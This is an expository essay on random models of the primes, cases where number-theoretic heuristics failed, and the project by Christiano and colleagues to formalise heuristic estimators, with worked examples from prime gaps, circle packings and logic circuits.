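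GPT-6 Astra obtained the strongest bound with a different idea. After a fairly classical first stage, its proof shifts the whole interval by multiples of the product of the primes already used, which preserves all the divisibility arranged so far. The proof shows that some short shift also makes each leftover number divisible by a larger prime.

This is the first bound with the square of log log X, but it is still far from the prediction. The average gap is log X, and the models predict that the largest gap is about log X times the average. When X has a million digits, log X is about 2.3 million, while (log log X)² is about 215.

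### How much do the counts vary?

The largest gaps are rare events. The models also differ about ordinary intervals, where the evidence is much clearer.

Suppose we give each prime p a weight of log p and add up the weights in an interval of H numbers near N. The total averages about H. In Cramér's model the draws are independent, so the variance is about H log N. Montgomery and Soundararajan (2004), in *Primes in short intervals*, conjecture a variance of about

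H log(N/H)

and a bell-shaped distribution, when H lies between two fixed powers of N. When H is √N, this is the halving of Cramér's variance mentioned earlier. For intervals of a million numbers near 10¹², it means that the number of primes typically differs from its average by about 135 instead of 190.

The difference comes from pairs of numbers in the same interval. Each pair adds a term to the variance, and this term measures how much more or less often both numbers are prime than they would be if they were independent. For two numbers that differ by d, the term is the singular series of the pair minus 1. By Gallagher's theorem, these terms average to zero in the limit. But an interval of length H contains about H²/2 pairs, so even a tiny average shortfall can add up to a large total.

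For example, the 45 pairs among 10 consecutive numbers have singular series that add up to only 31.7. For the 4,950 pairs among 100 consecutive numbers, the total is about 4,700. The average per pair rises from 0.70 to 0.95, but the total shortfall grows from about 13 to about 250. For large H, the shortfall lowers the variance by about H log H, from H log N to H log(N/H).

This derivation assumes the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture with errors of about √N. The variance formula has separate support from the zeros of the zeta function. Daniel Goldston and Hugh Montgomery showed that, given the Riemann hypothesis, the formula is equivalent to a strong form of Montgomery's conjecture about the spacing of the zeros.

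The effect is large enough to see in very old data. *Biases in the Distribution of Primes in Short Intervals* (Freiberg, 2026) reproduces a tally from Gauss's papers that sorts the 10,000 blocks of 100 numbers between two and three million by how many primes they contain. The average is 6.8 primes per block, and the variance is about 4.1. Cramér's model predicts a variance of 6.3, while the formula of Montgomery and Soundararajan, with its next term included, predicts 4.0.

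Montgomery and Soundararajan write that for intervals whose length is a fixed power of N, Cramér's model is "actually inaccurate on average". A defender of the model could reasonably have set aside Maier's theorem because it concerns exceptional intervals, but that defence doesn't work when the model is wrong on average.

Granville's model doesn't fix this. A candidate that enters the set with probability q contributes q(1 − q) to the variance of the count, so the variance is lower than the average count by a proportion q, which is 22 percent near 10¹². This reduction tends to zero as the numbers grow, while the true reduction for intervals of length √N tends to one half.

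The random sieve model gives the smaller variance, at least for intervals shorter than its cutoff. The chance that two numbers both survive the sieve is almost exactly the singular series times 1/(log N)², so the pairs produce the same shortfall as before.

### Intervals about as long as the average gap

If H is only a few times log N, Cramér's model correctly predicts that the number of primes in an interval of length H follows, in the limit, the Poisson distribution, the standard law for counts of rare independent events. If λ is the average number of primes, the chance of finding exactly m is e^(−λ)λ^m/m!.

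Freiberg works out the first correction, assuming a uniform version of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. The Poisson chance has to be multiplied by

1 − (log H + 1.415)/(2H) × ((m − λ)² − m).

The second factor in the correction, (m − λ)² − m, is negative when m is close to λ and positive when m is far from it. The correction therefore makes counts near the average more common. Independent draws give a correction of the same form, but with 1 in place of log H + 1.415. For intervals of 59 numbers up to 10⁹, where λ is about 3, the correction for the primes is 5.5 times as large as the one for independent draws.

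| Primes in the interval | Poisson | Independent draws | Freiberg's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 22.4% | 23.0% | 25.5% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.3% |

To test the formula, Freiberg counted the primes in every interval of this length that starts below 10⁹. The absolute differences between the observed and predicted proportions add up to 0.159 for the Poisson distribution (averaged over the changing density), 0.133 for independent draws and 0.030 for the corrected formula. The other eight combinations of size and length gave similar results. The formula also fits the earlier finding that gaps more than three times the average are much rarer among primes up to a million than the exponential law predicts.

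The correction comes from the same shortfall in pairs. Freiberg explains it with a model that combines the other two. For each prime up to H³, the model removes the numbers with one randomly chosen remainder, and it then draws independently among the survivors. The main difficulty in the proof was controlling sums of singular series over larger and larger sets of shifts. GPT-6 Astra proposed the solution, which is to treat these sums as averages over a random sieve and control them with bounds on the number of survivors.

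### The error over long ranges

Pintz found another contradiction in the total number of primes up to x. If each prime p is counted with weight log p, the total in Cramér's model has a variance of about x log x, so it typically differs from its average by about √(x log x). But Cramér had proved in 1920, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the squared error for the actual primes averages at most a constant times x. Their typical error is therefore at most about √x, and the model's error is too large by a factor of about √log x.

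This explains a discrepancy in the figures for 10¹⁸. The number of elements in the random set up to that point would typically differ from the integral of 1/log t by about 155 million, while the number of primes differs from it by 22 million. Without the weights, the size of the difference suggested by Cramér's theorem is √x/log x, or about 24 million.

The contradiction does not depend on the Riemann hypothesis. The model predicts too large an error if the hypothesis is true, and an error that is sometimes much too small if it is false.

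A model with independent draws can match Cramér's theorem only if nearly all its candidates are prime. If the list of candidates near x includes all the primes, and q is the probability that gives the right density, then the expected number of members is about x/log x and the variance is about (1 − q)x/log x. Cramér's theorem requires a variance of at most a constant times x/(log x)², so 1 − q must be at most a constant divided by log x. Almost every candidate must therefore be prime, and we would have to know nearly all the primes to write down the list.

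Pintz concludes that a useful model must have dependent members. The random sieve model meets this condition because one draw for the prime p affects every pth number. His theorem therefore doesn't rule out the model, but it also doesn't show that the model predicts the average error correctly.

### Extreme counts

Granville and Lumley use a model like Granville's to predict the largest and smallest number of primes in intervals of a given length that start between x and 2x. They conjecture that the largest number grows surprisingly slowly as the length increases from log x to (log x)².

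Even Cramér's model explains part of the reason. Near 10¹², these lengths are about 28 and 763. From the shorter length to the longer, the average number of primes rises from 1 to 28, but the largest number that chance would produce among a trillion intervals rises only from about 13 to about 70. The largest number is therefore about 13 times the average in the shorter intervals, where the average is low, but only about 2.5 times the average in the longer ones.

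Divisibility matters most in short intervals. Nine primes near 10¹² must span at least 31 numbers, because nine numbers in a shorter span would include every remainder modulo some small prime, so one of them would be divisible by it. An interval of 28 numbers can therefore contain at most 8 primes, but Cramér's model would almost certainly put 12 or more in at least one of the trillion intervals. Models that remove multiples of small primes before choosing at random rule out such clusters.

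The calculations only partly support the conjectures, and Granville and Lumley say there may be room for some modifications. They also grouped intervals by how many candidates remain after removing multiples of small primes. Comparing their results with the new correction, Freiberg notes that the number of primes within each group varied less than it would with independent draws. But that correction applies to typical counts and isn't accurate enough to estimate the chances of very rare ones, so it doesn't determine what the extremes should be.

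| Question | Model that answers it | Model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| How many primes are there up to x, to within roughly √x? | All three | None |
| How often are n and n + 2 both prime? | Random sieve model, and Granville's in the limit | Cramér's |
| Do some intervals of length (log x)³ have a fixed percentage too many primes? | Granville's and the random sieve model | Cramér's |
| How long is the largest gap up to x? | Undecided: Granville's and the random sieve model give at least 1.12(log x)² | Undecided: Cramér's gives (log x)² |
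| How much do counts vary between intervals of length √N near N? | Random sieve model | Cramér's and Granville's |
| How often does an interval a few times log N long contain exactly m primes? | All three in the limit, and Freiberg's combined model for the first correction | Cramér's, for the first correction |
| How large is the average error in the number of primes up to x? | No useful model with independent draws | Cramér's and Granville's |

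## How else have heuristics about whole numbers gone wrong?

Most of the failures described so far came from divisibility by small primes. Heuristics about whole numbers have also failed because of algebraic identities, laws that connect remainders on division by different numbers, and effects too small to appear in the leading term of a formula. In a few cases the heuristic was right, and the mistake was in a conjecture based on tables or a fruitless search.

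### Hidden algebra

Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. In 1971 Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam had asked what to expect if the nth powers were a random set of the same density. Christiano and colleagues work through a version of the estimate:

1. Let a be the larger of the two numbers on the left, so b is at most a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ, a range of aⁿ whole numbers.
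2. Exactly a numbers in this range have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, one for each b from 1 to a.
3. About (2^(1/n) − 1)a numbers in the range are nth powers, rounded down to a whole number.
4. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for this a is a × (2^(1/n) − 1)a ÷ aⁿ, or a constant divided by a^(n−2).
5. Add these up over all a.

For n = 4 the terms shrink like 1/a², so the sum is finite, and it gives about a 2.8 percent chance of a solution. The rounding matters because no fourth power lies between a⁴ and 2a⁴ until a = 6. The chance is 0.14 percent for n = 5 and 0.005 percent for all larger n together.

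Further arguments move the figure for n = 4 in both directions:

| Consideration | Chance of a solution at n = 4 |
|---|---|
| Initial estimate | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6, because 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power | 2.3% |
| A solution whose numbers share a factor is a multiple of a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
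| Fourth powers leave only the remainders 0 and 1 on division by 5 | 2.2% |

Most of the remaining chance comes from small numbers. Checking a modest number of cases therefore brings the estimate down to about 0.01 percent.

For n = 3 the terms shrink only as fast as 1/a, so their sum is infinite and the heuristic predicts solutions with probability 1. Solutions should still be rare, with about one for a up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. In fact there are none. When three are expected, the chance of finding none is 5 percent, so a search up to a million would not have refuted the estimate on its own.

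An identity does. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

(a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹)³ + (−a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹)³ = (3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶))³.

Any solution therefore leads to another, far larger one. The identity still works if we multiply both c³ and the right-hand side by a constant, so we can try it on an equation that does have solutions. From 1³ + 2³ = 9 × 1³ we get 919³ − 271³ = 9 × 438³.

The estimate treated different values of a as independent chances of a solution, but one solution would generate infinitely many others. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution to a³ + b³ = c³ would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues note that mathematicians knew the identity centuries before anyone proved Fermat's last theorem, and that the identity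 is much easier to find than a proof.

The heuristic did better on a conjecture of Euler's. In 1769 Euler guessed that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. There are about N³ choices of a, b and c up to N, and a number near N⁴ has a chance of about 1/(4N³) of being a fourth power, so each doubling of N adds about the same expected number of solutions. The expected total up to N is roughly (log N)/10, not counting rearrangements. This grows without limit, but it is only about 1.4 when N is a million.

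Noam Elkies found a solution in 1988. Roger Frye then found the smallest one:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

The heuristic was right and the conjecture was false. The expected number of solutions grows as slowly here as it does for cubes, where the heuristic was wrong. Christiano and colleagues think the reversal for cubes is very distinctive, and that a naive prediction of a few sparse solutions is typically correct. That is plausible, but they support it with only this example.

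### Laws that connect different remainders

If three circles all touch one another, exactly two other circles touch all three. Adding those two, then doing the same for every new triple, produces an infinite pattern called an Apollonian circle packing. The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, with a minus sign for an outer circle that encloses the rest. If three touching circles have curvatures a, b and c, and one of the two circles that touch them all has curvature d, then the other has curvature 2(a + b + c) − d. So if the first four curvatures are whole numbers, all of them are. For example, if the first four are −3, 5, 8 and 8, the next circles have curvatures 12, 21 and 45.

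Every curvature in this packing leaves a remainder of 0, 5, 8, 12, 20 or 21 when divided by 24. Other packings have similar lists, and Elena Fuchs proved that no other modulus adds a restriction. The local-global conjecture was that every large enough number with a permitted remainder occurs as a curvature. Ronald Graham and colleagues proposed it in 2003, and Fuchs and Katherine Sanden later revised it.

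There was a good heuristic reason to believe that all but finitely many permitted numbers occur as curvatures. The number of circles with curvature up to N grows like N^1.31, so the average number of times that a permitted number near N occurs grows like N^0.31. If those occurrences behaved like independent draws, the chance that a number never occurs would shrink fast enough for the claim to follow from the Borel–Cantelli lemma. Jean Bourgain and Alex Kontorovich proved that almost all permitted numbers occur.

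Haag, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) nevertheless proved, in *The local-global conjecture for Apollonian circle packings is false*, that the conjecture fails for infinitely many packings. The packing that starts from −3, 5, 8 and 8 contains no perfect squares, even though the squares of all multiples of 6, such as 36, 144 and 324, leave permitted remainders.

The proof uses the Kronecker symbol (b/a). When the whole numbers a and b have no common factor, the symbol is 1 or −1, and it is always 1 if b is a perfect square.

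1. The circle with curvature 5 touches circles with curvatures −3, 8, 12 and 45, among others. Apart from multiples of 5, these all leave remainder 2 or 3 on division by 5, whereas squares leave 1 or 4. The symbol (b/5) is therefore −1 for every such neighbour. Around every other circle, too, the symbol has a single value.
2. Quadratic reciprocity, a law that Gauss published a proof of in 1801, relates (b/a) to (a/b). Every curvature in this packing leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4, and in that case the law makes the two symbols equal. Touching circles whose curvatures have no common factor therefore share the same value.
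3. Chains of such circles connect any two circles in the packing, so the value is −1 everywhere.
4. A circle whose curvature was a perfect square would have the value 1, so there is no such circle.

Checking one modulus at a time could not have revealed this, because no single remainder is forbidden. The obstruction relates the remainder when b is divided by a to the remainder when a is divided by b.

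Haag and colleagues came across it while working on another problem. They noticed that curvatures of the form 24m² never occur in the same packing as curvatures of the form 8n² with n not a multiple of 3, although some packings permit both. The missing squares barely affect overall counts. Up to 10¹⁰, the packing above permits about 2.5 billion numbers, and only 16,666 of those are squares. Because the squares are so few, the result doesn't conflict with the theorem of Bourgain and Kontorovich.

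Haag and colleagues now conjecture that only finitely many permitted numbers are missing, apart from certain families of multiples of squares and fourth powers. Their computations, which reach 10¹² for some packings, appear to support this. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Local-Global Conjecture is False for Generalized Circle Packings*, found similar obstructions in four other types of packing. But Kontorovich has proved the local-global conjecture for a counterpart made of spheres, so the original reasoning works in some settings.

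Polynomials over finite fields supplied some of the best evidence for the Hardy–Littlewood formula, but the natural counterpart of the Bateman–Horn conjecture fails for some of them. Take coefficients from the field with two elements, where 1 + 1 = 0, and consider g⁸ + u³, where g is any polynomial in the variable u. No prime polynomial divides all of these values, since g = 0 gives u³ and g = 1 gives u³ + 1, which have no common factor. The formula therefore predicts infinitely many primes of this form, but there are none. For example, g = u + 1 gives

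u⁸ + u³ + 1 = (u³ + u + 1)(u⁵ + u³ + u² + u + 1).

If g has no constant term, u divides the value. Otherwise the value has an even number of prime factors, so it can't be prime. This follows from Richard Swan's 1962 theorem, which determines whether the number of factors is even or odd. The exponent 8 matters because the derivative of g⁸ is 8g⁷g′, which is zero when 1 + 1 = 0.

The parity obstacle prevents sieve methods from ruling out a relation like this for whole numbers, and for these polynomials it does occur. In 2008 Brian Conrad, Keith Conrad and Robert Gross showed how to measure the imbalance between even and odd numbers of factors, and they used that measurement to correct the predicted number of primes. The uncorrected formula is still right in other cases, and *Möbius cancellation on polynomial sequences and the quadratic Bateman-Horn conjecture* (2020) proves it for quadratic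 polynomials over some finite fields.

### Chebyshev's bias

In the limit, half of the odd primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and half leave remainder 3. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that remainder 3 seems to be more common. Granville and Martin give the history and the counts in *Prime Number Races*. Remainder 1 first takes the lead at the prime 26,861 and loses it at the next prime, 26,863. It does not lead again until 616,841. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the lead still changes infinitely often.

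The squares of primes explain the bias. In the formulas that connect primes with zeros, the square of a prime counts as half a prime, and the combined total of primes and squares balances between the two remainders. The square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1, so that remainder reaches the same total with fewer actual primes. The difference is half the number of odd primes up to √x.

| x | Actual lead of remainder 3 | Half the number of odd primes up to √x |
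|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 25 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 147 | 84 |

The match is rough because the zeros of a Dirichlet L-function add waves about as large as the bias itself.

We can see so small a bias only because the primes are spread more evenly over the two remainders than coin tosses would be.

Stanisław Knapowski and Pál Turán conjectured in 1962 that the percentage of x for which remainder 3 leads tends to 100. Jerzy Kaczorowski and Peter Sarnak independently found that this was wrong, because the percentage keeps fluctuating and has no limit. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Sarnak obtained a definite answer by giving each x a weight of 1/x. With this weighting, remainder 3 leads 99.59 percent of the time.

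That figure depends on two unproved hypotheses. One is the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The other is that the heights of the zeros above the real axis are linearly independent, which means that no combination of them with whole-number coefficients adds up to zero unless all the coefficients are zero. This prevents the waves from staying in step with one another. The explanation of Chebyshev's bias therefore makes its own assumption of independence, about zeros instead of primes.

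Hayani (2025), in *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence*, avoids this second hypothesis by weighting each prime p by 1/√p. With these weights the waves usually die away, while the lead of remainder 3 grows like half of log log x. Remainder 3 then leads for all x outside a set whose share of the numbers tends to zero. This result still assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

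### The last digits of consecutive primes

A much larger bias appears when we compare each prime with the next one. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. A simple random model suggests that the last digits of consecutive primes are almost unrelated, so each of the 16 possible pairs should occur about 6.25 million times among the first 100 million primes. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016), in *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, report these counts, in millions:

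| | Next prime ends in 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime ends in 1 | 4.62 | 7.43 | 7.50 | 5.44 |
| 3 | 6.01 | 4.44 | 7.04 | 7.50 |
| 7 | 6.37 | 6.76 | 4.44 | 7.43 |
| 9 | 7.99 | 6.37 | 6.01 | 4.62 |

A prime has the same last digit as the one before it only 18.1 percent of the time, instead of 25 percent.

Part of the shortfall would occur even with independent draws. After a prime that ends in 1, numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9 all come before the next number that ends in 1, and any of them could be prime. If we draw independently among numbers with these four endings, at the density of primes in this range, the last digit repeats about 20 percent of the time. But Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan point out that this effect fades faster than the rest of the bias as the numbers grow. *Some heuristics on the gaps between consecutive primes* (2011) attributes the high count of 1 followed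 by 7 to the fact that 6 is the most common gap between primes in this range.

Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan derive the bias from the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. For each h, they estimate how often n and n + h are both prime with no prime in between, then add these estimates over all h that give the last digits in question. The bias comes mainly from the same shortfall in the singular series that makes the number of primes in intervals vary less than Cramér's model predicts. The corrections for a prime p average to 1 only if we include the difference 0, which is a multiple of p and so has a correction above 1. Two different primes can't differ by 0, so that contribution is missing. Since 0 is a multiple of 10, its absence lowers the total for differences that are multiples of 10, which are the ones that repeat the last digit.

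In the resulting formula, each repeated ending falls short of an even split by a proportion of about

1.5 × log log x/log x.

This tends to zero, so the 16 pairs do become equally common in the limit. But the convergence is extremely slow, and near 10¹⁰⁰ the shortfall is still almost 4 percent. For primes up to 10¹², a more exact version of the formula gives these predictions, in billions:

| Last digits | Even split | Predicted | Actual |
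|---|---|---|---|
| 1 then 1 | 2.350 | 1.863 | 1.848 |
| 1 then 3 | 2.350 | 2.717 | 2.706 |
| 1 then 7 | 2.350 | 2.682 | 2.704 |
| 1 then 9 | 2.350 | 2.141 | 2.145 |
| 9 then 1 | 2.350 | 2.893 | 2.867 |

The formula predicts that 1 is followed by 3 more often than by 7. The counts show the opposite for every x from 41,231 to about 508 billion, after which the predicted order takes over. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan suspect that the smaller terms they left out cause the delay. Anyone whose table stopped at 100 billion would have had good reason to think the prediction wrong.

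### When the tables were misleading

Gauss's integral of 1/log t is larger than the number of primes up to x in every large case anyone has computed. At x = 10²², it is too large by about 1.9 billion. The squares of primes cause this too. But Littlewood proved that the order reverses infinitely often, and calculations by Carter Bays and Richard Hudson suggest that the first reversal comes near 1.398 × 10³¹⁶.

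The Mertens conjecture also agreed with every table of computed values, but it was false. It concerns M(x), the sum of values assigned to the whole numbers from 1 to x. A number has the value 1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of different primes, and 0 if any prime divides it more than once. In 1897 Mertens conjectured that M(x) stays between −√x and √x for x above 1. For x between 200 and 10¹⁴, the absolute value of M(x) stays below 0.6√x.

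A crude heuristic would have cast doubt on the Mertens conjecture. If independent coin tosses decided the signs, M(x) would typically be about 0.78√x in size, and with probability 1 it would exceed √x infinitely often. In 1942 Albert Ingham gave a better reason for doubt. M(x)/√x is a sum of waves from the zeros of the zeta function, and Ingham showed that if the heights of the zeros are linearly independent, the waves must sometimes line up and make the sum as large as we like. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele used 2,000 zeros to show that the waves line up well enough for M(x) to pass √x, which disproved the conjecture. Nobody has found a specific x at which this happens.

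In 1973 Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards showed that two conjectures in Hardy and Littlewood's 1922 paper can't both be true. One is the prime tuples conjecture. The other is that the interval from 1 to y contains at least as many primes as any later interval of y consecutive numbers. The second conjecture seems plausible because primes thin out as numbers grow, and no count has ever contradicted it.

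Hensley and Richards asked how many shifts we can fit into a window of y numbers without covering every remainder for some prime. If the prime tuples conjecture is true, any such set of shifts gives infinitely many groups of primes. We can centre the window on 0 so that it includes small numbers on both sides. The window from −1,579 to 1,579 contains 3,159 numbers, including 249 primes and their 249 negatives. That makes 498, compared with 446 primes from 1 to 3,159. We have to drop some of the 498 to leave a remainder free for every prime, but Hensley and Richards proved that in long enough windows, more numbers are left than there are primes from 1 to y.

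Later searches found 447 suitable shifts in a window of 3,159 numbers, one more than the number of primes up to 3,159. The prime tuples conjecture therefore predicts that some intervals of that length contain 447 primes. The first such interval probably lies beyond 10¹⁷⁴, too far out to find by ordinary counting. Nobody has proved which of the two conjectures is false. Most number theorists favor the prime tuples conjecture, and I think the evidence supports them. There is a reason behind its predictions, and they have passed precise tests, whereas the other conjecture rests mainly on the tables.

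### What could a careful reasoner have foreseen?

In most of these cases, the missing fact was available long before anyone noticed the error. Quadratic reciprocity was two centuries old when Graham and colleagues proposed the local-global conjecture. The bias in last digits and the conflict that Hensley and Richards found both follow from a formula published in 1922. Buchstab's result preceded Maier's theorem by almost fifty years.

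Some of the predictions had visible weaknesses. For cubes, the expected number of solutions grows so slowly that even a moderate dependence between solutions could change the answer, and mathematicians already knew ways to make new solutions of such equations from old ones. The prediction that last digits split evenly applied only in the limit. At two billion, log log x/log x is still about 0.14, so deviations of 20 or 30 percent should not have been shocking. Anyone who had tried the coin-toss model on the Mertens conjecture would have doubted the tables.

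The failure for circle packings was much harder to foresee. Near 10¹⁰ the average permitted number should occur hundreds of times, so neither bad luck nor a modest correlation could plausibly explain a missing one. But an exact law can exclude a number however often it is expected to occur. Mathematicians had also looked for obstructions, and Fuchs had proved that the list of forbidden remainders was complete. Finding the missing squares required comparing the curvatures of touching circles, although the conjecture concerned only one curvature at a time.

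## What would it take to make such arguments precise?

In each case, someone had to decide which random model suited the question and which facts about whole numbers to correct for. Nobody has written down rules for making those decisions. Christiano and colleagues set out to find some in 2022, and the hardest part has been combining several pieces of partial information about how quantities are related.

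### Why a list of models is not a theory

A number theorist can choose between Cramér's model, Granville's and the random sieve model, but Christiano and colleagues don't regard such a list as a theory. Each model covers few questions, and people decide informally when it applies. For example, Cramér's model is supposed to suit "global" questions about the primes, but there is no definition of which questions are global.

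Many convincing heuristic arguments also use no random substitute. For example, we can ask whether SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, turns any string of 256 bits into 256 zeros. If we treat the inputs to each of its steps as independent, every output bit is 0 half the time, so each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of giving all zeros. The chance that at least one does is then about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent.

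An obvious remedy is to start from Cramér's model, let anyone add a property of the primes that they can prove, and then treat the primes as a random set with that property. Adding the fact that only one prime is even would correct the model's prediction about consecutive primes. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the same rule can yield practically any conclusion.

The statement "either 1,000,000 is prime, or the primes up to 100 are exactly 2, 3, 5, …, 97" is easy to prove because its second half is true. In Cramér's model, the first half has a probability of about 7 percent and the second about 10⁻²³, because the second requires nearly a hundred independent draws to come out in one particular way. So practically all the random sets that satisfy the statement contain 1,000,000, and we would have to conclude that 1,000,000 is almost certainly prime.

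We can't solve this by adding every true fact, because that would leave only the primes themselves, as raising the cutoff in Granville's model does. A theory would need rules for which facts we may add and how each one changes the estimate.

### Heuristic estimators

Logicians made the idea of proof precise by describing a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and reports whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for heuristic arguments, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess at the quantity's value. It needs a set because, although one valid proof settles a question, a heuristic argument may have to be combined with arguments against it.

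*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit from 0 to 9 is equally plausible. The average is 4.5, so the estimate for Y is 90. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the next one is 4 brings it back to 90. Once we have worked out all 20 digits, the estimate is the exact sum, 78.

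Write G(X; Π) for the estimate of X given the set of arguments Π. The 2022 paper lists six properties that G should have:

| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | G(c; Π) = c | The estimate of a known number is that number. |
| Linearity | G(aX + bY; Π) = a G(X; Π) + b G(Y; Π) | Estimates add up in the same way as the quantities. |
| Respect for proofs | If X ≥ 0 has a proof, there is an argument π such that G(X; Π) ≥ 0 for every Π containing π | Once the proof is in, no other argument can take the estimate below the proved bound. |
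| Irrelevant arguments | G(X; Π, π) = G(X; Π) if π has no bearing on X | Beside-the-point arguments change nothing. |
| Repetition and order | G(X; Π) = G(X; Π′) if Π and Π′ contain the same arguments | Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing. |
| Presumption of independence | G(XY; Π) = G(X; Π) × G(Y; Π) if Π gives no reason to think X and Y are related | Multiply by default. |

The rules about irrelevant arguments and independence are still informal. The phrase "no reason to think X and Y are related" is imprecise in the same way as "no obvious reason" in Tao's heuristics, and making it precise is most of the problem.

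Reasonable-looking estimators fail even the simpler tests. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint of the best bounds proved so far. Let A and B be complicated quantities that are each either 0 or 1, about which we can prove nothing else. The estimator gives 1/2 for AB, and also for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The estimator isn't linear, because these four estimates add up to 2, while the products themselves always add up to 1 (exactly one of them is 1 and the others are 0).

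An estimator also has to merge arguments that lead to different answers. For the primes, we can combine the corrections for 2 and 3 using the Chinese remainder theorem, but there is usually no such theorem. Christiano and colleagues discuss a network of points joined by one-way links, each with a weight. They ask for the total weight of all the round trips that visit every point once, where a trip's weight is the product of the weights of its links. A naive estimate uses the average weight of a link. We can correct it for the weights of the links out of each point, or for the weights of the links into each point. If we treat these two considerations as independent, we can apply both corrections.

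This usually helps, but when a few links are much heavier than the rest, the result can be far worse than the naive estimate. The combined calculation is based on drawing links at random in proportion to their weights, so a heavy link is likely to come up twice. A repeated link rules out a round trip on both counts at once, so the two considerations aren't independent. A third factor corrects for this.

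Christiano and colleagues propose testing whether an estimator is good by using heuristic arguments held back from its designer, since any program could pass a fixed test by storing the answers. For each convincing informal argument, there should be a formal version that brings the estimate close to the expected figure and keeps it there, whatever other arguments anyone adds. For SHA-256, revisions of around 2⁻²⁵⁶ to a probability are easy to justify, but justifying one of 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery about the function.

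### How valid arguments can mislead

The twin prime corrections showed that a valid argument can make an estimate worse, and Christiano and colleagues argue that even an ideal estimator could not avoid this. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and we know nothing else about them. Our estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise it to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof doubles the error from 1 to 2.

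Someone who chooses which arguments to present can distort our estimate much more. For example, 50 of 100 such quantities might be 1 and the other 50 might be −1. If we see proofs for only the positive ones, we estimate the sum as 50 when it is actually 0, even though every proof is correct.

With an infinite sum, there may be no limit to the error. Let f(x) be 1 or −1 for each whole number x, with no pattern, and add up f(x)/x^(2/3) over all x. The positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the total is typically about 2 in size. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity. Someone who reported only the positive terms up to about x = 300,000 could push the estimate to 100, and could double it by continuing.

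Hearing from both sides doesn't solve this. Suppose instead that f(x) is 2 for a third of the numbers and −1 for the rest, which still averages zero. Two debaters take turns revealing one value each. The debater arguing for a high total reveals a 2 each time, and the other can only reveal a −1, so the estimate grows without limit even though the true total is finite. Knowing bounds on the total doesn't solve the problem either. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1 but whose estimate can swing between those bounds forever.

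To correct for selection, we would need to know how someone chose the arguments, and a heuristic estimator doesn't have that information. Christiano and colleagues think the worst problems occur only with badly behaved quantities like these sums. They say that if the problems also affected ordinary quantities, it would call the whole project into question.

### Three bits and six gates

Logic circuits are a simpler setting than number theory in which to look for an estimator. A circuit takes bits, each 0 or 1, and passes them through gates. An AND gate returns 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. The task is to estimate how often the last gate returns 1 when the input bits are random.

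The example that Christiano and colleagues use has three input bits, and its last gate is an XOR fed by two AND gates. Here is a circuit with the same probabilities:

- A = (z₁ OR z₂) AND (z₁ XOR z₃)
- B = (z₂ OR z₃) AND (z₁ XOR z₃)
- output = A XOR B

The simplest estimator treats the two inputs of every gate as independent. Each OR gate then returns 1 with probability 3/4, and z₁ XOR z₃ is 1 with probability 1/2, so A and B each have probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The output is 1 if A is 1 and B is 0 or the other way round, which gives

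3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64.

Only two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), give an output of 1. The true probability is therefore 2/8, and the estimate is almost twice that.

The figures for A and B are correct, and the error enters only at the last gate. A and B share an input, so they tend to be 1 together. Both are 1 for two of the eight input combinations, a probability of 16/64, while assuming independence gives 9/64. The probability of the output is that of A plus that of B, minus twice the probability of both, or 3/8 + 3/8 − 4/8 = 2/8. An argument about this circuit could therefore be very short, because it needs to contain only the observation that A and B are worth tracking as a pair.

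Running the circuit on random inputs instead would take about 2²⁵⁶ runs to distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², while an argument about the circuit's structure may do it in far fewer steps. Christiano and colleagues also object that random testing doesn't explain the result. If a thousand runs all return 1, we have strong evidence that the circuit nearly always returns 1, but we still don't know why.

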